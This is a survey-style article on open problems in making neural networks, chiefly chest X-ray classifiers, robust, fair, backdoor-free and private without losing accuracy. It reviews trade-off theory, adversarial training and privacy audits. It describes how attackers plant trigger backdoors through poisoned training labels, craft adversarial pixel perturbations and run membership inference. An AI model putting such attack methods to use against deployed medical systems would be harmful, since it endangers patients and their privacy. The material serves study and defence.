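# Open problems in making neural networks robust, fair, backdoor-free and private without losing accuracy

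## The four properties and what it means to lose no accuracy

A neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, often millions of them. Developers fit the weights to labelled examples and measure the network's accuracy by how often it is right on new examples. A very accurate network can still have serious faults. A tiny change to the input may flip the output. Some groups of people may get worse results than others. A person who tampered with the training data may control the output through a hidden signal, and an outsider may be able to work out whose records were used in training. Researchers have defences against each of these faults individually. It is an open problem whether one network can be free of all four and still be as accurate as it would otherwise have been.

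### Fitting a network to examples

Consider a network that reads chest X-rays. Its input x is a grid of pixel brightnesses, its output is a probability for each possible diagnosis, and the label y is the diagnosis on record. The loss L is a number that is large when the network gives the recorded diagnosis a low probability. Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the N training images small:

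J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of weights raises it fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. To save computation, a step uses only a small random batch of m images. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, write the step as

θ ← θ − η · (1/m) Σ ∇L(θ; xⱼ, yⱼ)

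where η is the step size. Nothing in either formula refers to small pixel changes, patient groups, tampering or secrecy.

A low training loss does not show that a network will classify new inputs correctly. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, adapted a standard image network to tell COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs apart. By its fifth pass through the 600 training images, the network classified all of them correctly, but it classified 89.3% of 150 unseen images correctly. The 89.3% is its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary, unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Medical studies often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect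 ranking gives 1.

### The properties in a chest X-ray network

Robustness means that small pixel changes do not flip the diagnosis. Gabriel and Yusuf altered each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction raised the loss, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. The altered images looked the same to the eye. The test was small, and the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from about 54% to 70%. But the weakness is common, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites several comparisons of chest X-ray classifiers that all found it. The perturbation radius, ρ, is the largest change an attacker may make.

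Fairness means that the network treats patient groups alike, for instance by detecting the same share of illness in each. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied a network that matched or beat board-certified radiologists on several findings, but more often labelled ill patients healthy when they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate of this error differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had already found the same bias against under-served groups in earlier classifiers, using three large chest X-ray datasets. The features that define the groups, here sex, race and age, are called sensitive attributes.

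A network is backdoor-free if no hidden mark controls its output. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can stamp a small mark, the trigger, onto some training X-rays and label them all "healthy". The network learns to associate the mark with that label, so anyone who adds it to another X-ray can get a "healthy" diagnosis. *SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, measures attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the outcome the attacker chose. Ordinary testing gives little sign of a backdoor. In experiments on image classifiers, *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports accuracies on trigger-free images of 92 to 94% for untouched networks and 91 to 92% for poisoned ones. The poisoned networks assigned 90 to 93% of triggered images to the attacker's class. *Explainability Matters* (2021) examined backdoors in chest X-ray classifiers.

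Networks also learn to rely on marks that nobody planted. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on detecting collapsed lungs, and all six did worse when the image showed no chest drain. Doctors use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the models were probably detecting, in part, that a doctor had already made the diagnosis. This is a flaw but not a backdoor, because no attacker chose the mark.

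Finally, privacy means that the network does not reveal who was in the training set. Networks tend to be slightly more confident about the images they trained on, and a membership inference attack uses that difference to guess whether a given patient's record was among them. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that the harm depends heavily on the dataset. An attacker may learn nothing of interest from someone's membership in a general population sample, but if a hospital trained the network only on people with cancer, the attacker learns the person's diagnosis.

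### Why these are different kinds of claim

A claim that a network is robust covers all the inputs near a given one. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 grey levels, changing each pixel by at most 2% of the grey range allows up to eleven values per pixel. The number of possible altered images then has tens of thousands of digits, so nobody can test them all, even for one patient's image.

Fairness depends on both the network and the population it is used on. Suppose a network catches 95% of severe pneumonias and 70% of mild ones, in men and women alike. If half the cases in each sex are severe, it catches 82.5% of cases in both. At a hospital where women come in earlier, so that only a fifth of their cases are severe, the same network with the same weights catches 75% of the women's cases and still 82.5% of the men's. An audit at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of fairness at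 another. Askari and Golnari (2026) note in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* earlier evidence that fairness gaps in chest X-ray models need not carry over between sites.

Backdoors are hard to rule out because the defender does not know the trigger. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) calls a network backdoor-free when the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold. Measuring that rate requires inputs that contain the trigger, which only the attacker is sure to have. A hospital would want a guarantee that covers every trigger an unknown attacker might have chosen, such as a faint pattern over the whole image or a bright square in one corner. The square can change the image by more than the small amount that robustness covers, so a network can withstand every small change and still produce the attacker's chosen output when the square appears.

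Differential privacy (DP), the usual formal version of privacy, is a property of the training procedure. Training involves random choices, so the same data can yield many different networks. DP guarantees that adding or removing one training record barely changes the distribution of these networks. No one can tell from the finished weights alone whether training satisfied DP. For example, two hospitals might each have the same two networks, 1 and 2, both built from public data. Hospital A tosses a coin to decide which to release. Hospital B releases network 1 if a certain patient is in its files and network 2 if she is not. If both hospitals publish network 1, only hospital B has disclosed anything about the patient, because anyone who knows its rule can infer that she is in its files.

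An auditor who can only submit datasets and inspect the models that come back also cannot confirm any DP guarantee. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this under a standard cryptographic assumption, so someone has to check the training steps themselves.

### Guarantees and tests

A failed test can refute any of these claims, but a passed test is much weaker evidence because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried. For example, when Gabriel and Yusuf doubled the allowed pixel change from 2.1% to 4.3%, measured accuracy rose slightly, from 62.0% to 64.0%. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, cannot rise as the allowed change ρ grows, since an attacker who may make the larger change may also make the smaller one. The attack at 4.3% must therefore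 have missed a harmful change on at least three of the 150 images. Because attacks can miss harmful changes, they give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Certified accuracy gives a lower estimate, because it counts an input only when there is a proof that no allowed change affects the answer.

The same split exists in privacy. A DP proof gives an upper bound on how much a training procedure can leak, and an audit by attack gives a lower bound (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*). If the audit's lower bound exceeds the proof's upper bound, there is an error somewhere. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes such a case, in which a published implementation had seemed to outperform its rivals by a factor of 30, but an audit showed with 99.9999999% confidence that it did not provide the privacy it claimed.

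Average attack success can also hide the risk to individual patients. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients, which let them measure the attack on each patient separately. The attack often did little better than guessing across all records, but it succeeded almost every time for a small number of patients.

Fairness is the exception, or nearly so, because a fairness claim is about averages over a population. A large random sample from that population can support the claim with a known margin of error. The estimate is unreliable when groups are small or the sample comes from the wrong hospital.

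A guarantee applies only under its stated terms. Knolle and colleagues trained models with differential privacy for single records, and under the strictest setting the attack on some patients succeeded more often than the guarantee seemed to allow. Those patients had each contributed several images, and the guarantee protected each image separately.

### Accuracy compared with what?

All four properties are easy to achieve if accuracy does not matter. A network that labels every X-ray "healthy" never changes its output when a pixel changes or a mark appears, misses illness equally in all groups, and reveals nothing about its training data. The properties are difficult to achieve only when the network must not lose accuracy, and that loss has to be measured against a baseline.

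Most studies compare the defended network with an undefended one that has the same architecture and training data. Sun and colleagues, for instance, compare a repaired network with the original. In 2024, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* reported that private training on 193,311 chest X-rays reached 97% of the non-private AUC. This baseline isolates the effect of the defence. Mohammadi and colleagues, who reviewed 74 medical studies of differential privacy, ask researchers to always report it.

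Comparing a defended network only with an undefended one of the same architecture can also understate the accuracy lost. The private models in that review are mostly small, and according to the review, large vision transformers, a newer type of image network, tend to do badly under the noise that private training adds. Suppose a small network scores 88% without privacy and 87% with it, while the best known network for the task is a large one that scores 92%. Privacy lowers the small network's accuracy by only one point, but a hospital that would otherwise have bought the large network loses five points by choosing the private one.

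The most demanding baseline is the best possible classifier, which gives every image its most probable diagnosis. It still makes mistakes, because some X-rays are compatible with more than one disease. Nobody knows its accuracy on real X-rays, but it is the right baseline for deciding whether a property conflicts with accuracy at all.

### Three sources of cost

A defended network can be less accurate for three reasons. There may be no more accurate model with the property, which makes the loss unavoidable in principle. A more accurate model may exist, but finding it may take more training data than is available. Or there may be enough data, but the training method may fail to find that model. The invented figures below, which give the percentage of X-rays diagnosed correctly, show the three losses separately.

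| | Without the property | With the property | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| Best that any method could get from 10,000 images | 93 | 89 | 4 |
| What present training achieves | 92 | 86 | 6 |

In this example, the experimenter can measure only the total loss of six points. Two of those points can't be recovered even in principle, with any amount of data or any training method. Another two are lost because the property makes the task harder to learn from 10,000 images. The last two are lost because of the training method. If somebody later reaches 89% accuracy with the same images, that shows part of the loss was avoidable. Repeated failures to do better are much weaker evidence, because any of the three causes could explain them.

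Privacy offers a case where theory separates the terms. For convex problems, a simpler class than neural networks in which the loss has no misleading valleys, Bell and colleagues give the excess error of the best private methods as proportional to

1/√n + √(d · ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

Here n is the number of records, d is the number of parameters, and ε and δ are the privacy budget, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. The left-hand term is present even without privacy. The right-hand term is the loss due to privacy. This loss comes purely from having finite data, and it shrinks faster than the left-hand term as n grows. With d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and ignoring constants, the privacy term is more than three times the left-hand term at 100 records, about a third of it at 10,000, and about a thirtieth at a million.

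Results on X-rays suggest the same. For a large collection of X-rays, Mohammadi and colleagues list a fall in AUC from 89.7% to 84.0% at ε = 0.5, and to 87.4% at the looser ε = 7.9. On a much smaller set of children's X-rays, *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* found a fall from 96.0% to 84.8% with ε also near 0.5, roughly twice the loss. The two studies also differ in task and architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive. According to the review, pretraining on other images recovers much of the loss, and some private networks learned nothing useful without it. Privacy therefore does not inherently require that part of the loss. But pretraining both adds data and gives training a better starting point, so we can't tell from its success which of the two was lacking.

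In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) conclude from earlier work that training for robustness may raise accuracy when data are scarce, by discouraging the network from memorising its few examples, but is likely to lower it when data are plentiful.

### The Pareto front

When networks are compared on several measures, there is usually no single best one. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other network dominates, so a network on it cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

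In their audit, Askari and Golnari kept three pretrained image encoders fixed and trained only a final stage on top, either a linear layer or a larger network with a hidden layer. They measured the AUC for diagnosis and the AUC of a membership inference attack, where 0.5 means the attacker can only guess. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, they obtained the following results.

| Encoder and final stage | Diagnosis AUC (higher is better) | Attack AUC (lower is better) | Dominated by |
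|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | none |
| BiomedCLIP, hidden layer | 0.731 | 0.698 | RAD-DINO, linear |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | BiomedCLIP, linear |
| DINOv2, hidden layer | 0.715 | 0.827 | BiomedCLIP, linear |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | none |
| RAD-DINO, hidden layer | 0.766 | 0.907 | RAD-DINO, linear |

Only two models are on the front, and choosing between them means deciding how much diagnostic performance to give up for more privacy. But a hospital that uses RAD-DINO with the hidden layer can switch to the linear version and cut leakage sharply without a detectable loss of accuracy. The difference between 0.766 and 0.772 is about as large as the variation across the three training runs.

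The same paper also tests BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO on a second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, where all four models are on the front. Adding the hidden layer slightly improved diagnostic performance in both cases, from 0.799 to 0.804 for RAD-DINO, but it reduced privacy each time, a trade-off that did not appear on the first dataset. Both fronts include only models that have been trained, so they cannot show whether a trade-off is unavoidable. That depends on the front over all possible networks, which may lie well beyond either of them.

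## Whether robustness and accuracy conflict in principle

Without training any networks, mathematicians can study the best combinations of accuracy and robustness that any network could achieve. They assume a probability distribution for inputs and labels, derive the most accurate classifier and the most robust one, and check whether they are the same. Published answers differ mainly because researchers assume different distributions.

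### Robustness at a point and two kinds of error

A classifier g is robust at an input x with radius ρ if g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ within distance ρ of x. A robust classifier can still be wrong, like the network that labels every X-ray "healthy", so robust accuracy also requires the correct label y:

robust accuracy = Pr[ g(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ρ of x ]

Whether robustness and accuracy conflict depends on how one measures the distance between images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. Changing each of them by 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by only 0.031 in ℓ∞ distance but by 1.7 in ℓ2 distance.

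Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after some allowed change. In Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray test, the natural error was 10.7% and the boundary error was at least 27.3%. If the most accurate classifier has no boundary error, it is also the most robust, and there is no conflict. A conflict in principle exists only if every way of reducing the boundary error raises the natural error.

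### A distribution with a certain conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution in which robustness and accuracy conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, so it is sometimes wrong, but it is hard to attack because small changes cannot turn +1 into −1. Each of the other d features is only weakly correlated with y. It is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

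With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, a classifier that averages the weak features is far more accurate than one that uses only x₁.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and gives it exactly the distribution it has under the opposite label. No classifier, however complex, can then use the weak features to distinguish the altered example from an unaltered one with the opposite label.

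The bound follows in a few steps. Call an unmodified input consistent if x₁ matches its label and inconsistent if it does not, and let a and b be the classifier's error rates on the two kinds. Its clean error δ (an error rate here, not the privacy parameter) is

δ = pa + (1 − p)b

The attack makes a consistent input with label y look like an inconsistent input with label −y. The classifier therefore gets attacked consistent inputs right exactly as often as it gets unmodified inconsistent inputs wrong, and the same holds the other way round. Its accuracy under this attack is pb + (1 − p)a. For a given δ, that number is largest when all the errors fall on inconsistent inputs, so that a = 0 and b = δ/(1 − p). Hence

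robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only x₁ scores 95% on both measures. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points.

The bound covers all classifiers, so more data cannot remove the conflict. The training method still determines which classifier results. Tsipras and colleagues prove that training a linear classifier in the ordinary way on unlimited data yields over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst perturbed version of each example, yields the classifier that uses only x₁.

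To see whether images behave similarly, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Adding the weakly correlated pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This supports the premise that weakly correlated features carry information, but not the premise that the stronger features are too unreliable to classify accurately on their own.

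### How large the loss is in milder cases

In a Gaussian mixture, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, show that for two such classes, the most accurate classifier is rarely the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, which can change each feature by up to a radius ρ. When the features vary independently, one classifier is both only if every informative feature separates the classes by the same amount. But when ρ is small, the most robust classifier's loss of clean accuracy is only of order ρ², so halving ρ cuts the loss to about a quarter.

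Suppose two features have variance 1, and their class means are ±2 and ±1. The most accurate classifier weights them 2 to 1 and is right 98.73% of the time. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, the most robust classifier weights them 3 to 1 and is right 98.66% of the time on clean data. Robustness and accuracy therefore conflict in this example, but the difference in clean accuracy is less than 0.1 percentage points.

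The loss is much larger when the useful features are faint. For ℓ2 attacks on independent features, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best weight for feature i as

μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where μᵢ is the feature's mean, λᵢ is its variance, and τ is zero without an attacker and grows with ρ. Suppose feature A has means ±1 and variance 1, and feature B has means ±0.1 and variance 0.01. Each alone is equally informative. The most accurate classifier gives B ten times the weight of A and scores 92.1%, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.51 reduces that to 1.4%. The most robust classifier at this radius gives A five times the weight of B. It keeps 69% under attack, and its clean accuracy is 84.6%, a loss of more than seven points that no amount of data can recover.

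If all features have the same variance, τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and the decisions stay the same. So in the first example, with means ±2 and ±1, robustness and accuracy conflict under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. Whether they conflict can depend on the allowed attacks as well as on the data.

Kumano studies simplified versions of transformers, the networks behind language models. The simplified models learn each new task from labelled examples in their input. Their trade-off between robustness and accuracy remains even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples per task. Ordinary training also fails to reach the best robust accuracy unless all the informative directions in the data have the same variance.

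### The reply from class separation

The classes overlap in all these distributions. A bell curve never falls to zero, so any input could in principle come from either class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do not overlap, so the conflict disappears.

Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2ρ apart. Let the score fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i, divided by ρ, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest score. At any possible image, the score of its own class is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than ρ changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the smallest score. This classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at any radius below ρ.

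They then measured the ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four benchmarks, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs grouped into broad classes).

| Dataset | Usual radius ρ | Gap needed, 2ρ | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
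| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass by a clear margin after a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

However, the test is easy to pass. Two CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart if any one of their 3,072 numbers differs by 0.062, which is almost always true of unrelated photographs. Images of random noise with random labels would also pass, as would any sample of realistic size from the distribution with 10,000 weak features, where the conflict is certain. A gap between the images in a sample proves that some classifier is accurate and robust on that sample, but not that one exists for the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and to reach the stronger conclusion they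 have to assume that the datasets are representative of all the images that could occur.

Even if the whole distribution is separated, the proof does not help anyone train a network, because its classifier needs the distance to every image that a class could contain and a developer has only the training images. When Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially, its robust accuracy was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. They blame current training methods. To support this, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to one robust training method on SVHN. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. So part of the loss was avoidable with the same data, but the rest could still come from having too few images.

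### How many examples robust learning needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) gave the first proof that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning. For a certain pair of Gaussian classes in d dimensions, one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of ρ²√d / log d, as summarised in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024). Kumano proves a similar gap for transformers that learn from examples in their input. To come equally close to the best possible error, they need one example for ordinary prediction and on the order of √d for robust prediction. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

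The gap can be far larger. Prach and Lampert built a family of tasks in which every feature but the last is randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these features. The last feature is a tiny copy of the label, so an ordinary learner can always be right by reading it. A robust classifier also exists, because applying the rule to the large features gives the right label, and small changes cannot flip those features. But a robust learner has to discover the rule, and because the rule is arbitrary, knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the label of another.

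With a million training examples, the construction uses 27 features, and the large features can take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations of values. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these combinations and the learner has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%. The classes are nevertheless perfectly separated, because inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one feature. Separation therefore guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from a feasible amount of data.

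No natural rule is as arbitrary as this, so the authors checked how closely CIFAR-10 resembles the construction. They split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variance left only about 2% of the total, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. The 1,024 directions with the least variance account for 0.02% of the total, and a network using only these reached 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The top 16 directions account for 72% of the variance. A network using only these could memorise the training images almost perfectly but reached only 43% accuracy on test images.

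They then kept only the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones. Ordinary training reached 86%, but robust training only 35%. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint features that generalise well but that a robust network cannot use. With all directions present, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, while extra computation alone helped much less. One architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy when trained for accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy when trained for robustness. At five points per doubling, closing that gap would take about four million images instead of 50,000, and probably more, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches its ceiling.

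### How large a network has to be

A robust network may also need more parameters. The argument uses the Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small L means a smooth function, and smooth functions are harder to attack. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters (p no longer being a probability) that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have

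L ≥ a constant × √(nd/p)

A rough version of the argument starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that contain random noise. Ignoring constants, the chance that one fixed function matches the noise in a single label is about e^(−d/L²), and the chance that it matches all n is about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

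The CIFAR-10 training set has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. If images are scaled to a length of about 1 and constants are again ignored, a network with 1.5 million parameters that fits the noise has an L of at least 10. Reducing L to 1 requires about 154 million parameters.

For classifiers, L is a poor measure of robustness because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies L by ten without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues replace it with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. If a classifier fits noisy labels, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. With as many parameters as examples, this bound becomes 1/√d, or about 0.02 for CIFAR-10. In their experiments the average distance grew as networks got wider, but the CIFAR-10 networks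 in the main test were only about 50% accurate.

Both laws assume that the data are spread out in a way that makes smooth functions nearly constant, as Gaussian data are. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The lower bound on L then becomes of order n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 before constants, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The paper also links the law to errors on new data by showing that a sufficiently smooth function that fits label noise must have a higher robust loss on test data than on training data. For functions with a low robust loss, the bound on L depends on ρ and weakens as ρ grows.

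The size laws therefore do not show that robustness and accuracy conflict. They apply to networks that fit their training labels better than any function of the same kind could predict new ones, usually because the networks have memorised noise. A developer can avoid the loss of robustness by using a larger network or by not fitting the noise.

### Data with few underlying dimensions

The problem may also be easier than the number of pixels suggests, because real images vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary grids of pixels. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates of about 14 underlying dimensions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10. Von Berg and colleagues note that the d in their law can be the number of underlying dimensions when the data lie on a suitable low-dimensional surface. For CIFAR-10, nd then falls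 from 154 million to under 2 million.

The conflict also weakens when the data have low-dimensional structure. Javanmard and Mehrabi assume that k hidden factors, such as the slant of a digit, generate all d pixel values. If each factor affects many pixels, a small change in one factor moves the image a long way. In their simplest case, changing a factor by one unit moves the image by √(d/k), which is 7.5 for MNIST's values of d and k. An attacker who can move the image by at most 1 in ℓ2 distance can therefore imitate a factor change of only 0.13 units. They prove that as d/k grows, the boundary error of the most accurate classifier falls to zero, so it also becomes the most robust. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, each weak feature has its own independent noise, so the data fill every dimension.

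This result does not hold for every classifier. One that looks at a single pixel, for example, keeps its boundary error however large d/k becomes. If the attacker may change every pixel by ρ, the same formula requires ρ√k to be small, and extra pixels no longer help. The proof also assumes that every hidden factor changes the image strongly. The accuracy that Prach and Lampert got from the faintest directions of CIFAR-10 suggests that some informative factors may change it only weakly.

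### Which premises natural images meet

Robustness and accuracy conflict in principle only if some inputs are ambiguous at radius ρ, meaning that an allowed change can make them look just as typical of another class. The more such inputs there are, the more robustness can reduce accuracy. For there to be no conflict, the gap between classes must hold for every image that could occur, not just those in a dataset.

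For clear photographs of everyday objects, human vision is better evidence of such a gap than the measured distances. Prach and Lampert point out that people label these images accurately and that tiny perturbations do not mislead them. People also supply the labels that benchmarks count as correct, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists wherever people agree on the label and cannot notice the change. At the usual perturbation radii, both conditions hold for most of CIFAR-10.

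Tsipras and colleagues observe that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using faint features that people ignore. So human vision does not show that a robust classifier could get those extra images right. The same doubt applies when the evidence is faint. If the only sign of an early disease on an X-ray is a slight change in texture, an attacker allowed to alter every pixel slightly can erase it, and a robust network has to miss some cases that an ordinary one would catch. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security about more complicated tasks. The conflict is therefore probably close to zero for clear photographs and small radii, where robust networks' loss of accuracy must come mostly from limited data, network size or training. The loss may be partly unavoidable for medical images.

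## What robustness costs in practice and how it is proved

A robust network should be able to classify clear photographs almost as accurately as an ordinary one, but the robust networks researchers have trained are less accurate than that. Most of them come from adversarial training, and researchers estimate their robustness only by attacking them. A smaller group has proofs of robustness, but these networks have so far lost more accuracy.

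### Adversarial training step by step

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ max of L(θ; x′ᵢ, yᵢ) over all x′ᵢ within distance ρ of xᵢ ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is eight brightness levels out of 255. They start from a random point within the radius and repeat one step ten times:

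x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, not the weights. Each step moves every pixel by α, two brightness levels, in the direction that raises the loss. The clip operation keeps every pixel within eight levels of its original value. For example, a pixel that starts three levels above its original value and whose gradient stays positive rises to five, then seven, then stops at eight. After the tenth step, the developer updates the weights as usual, using the altered image. With this search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

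A common variant builds on the split into natural and boundary error. It minimizes the loss on the original image plus β times the disagreement between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5.

A ten-step search finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness, that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A network may learn to resist that search and still fail against a better one.

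Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks right after the first cut in the step size, then falls significantly as training continues. Developers now counter this with millions of synthetic images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures.

### Why attacks give only an upper estimate

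RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores robust networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Some follow the network's gradients, while one, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after all four attacks. But the attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, so their failure does not prove that the network is robust on that image.

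Some defences make adversarial inputs harder to find without making the network much more robust. One network on the leaderboard keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so its output changes abruptly and its gradients are of little use to an attacker. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.5% under AutoAttack, but a run of Square Attack with 30 restarts helped reduce that to 7.4%. MeanSparse, a more recent defence, is an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. It appeared to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the operation and cut the figure to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the unmodified network from Bartoldson and colleagues.

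Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and nobody can standardise them because each has to fit its target. RobustBench therefore treats them as a complement to AutoAttack and publishes the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

For adversarially trained networks without such added parts, AutoAttack seems to miss little. On CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 classes, a newer attack lowered the leading network's robust accuracy on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, an attack based on a different formulation of the problem matches AutoAttack but does not clearly beat it. These results are good evidence that AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy are close to the true values, but they do not prove it.

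### How much clean accuracy robust networks lose

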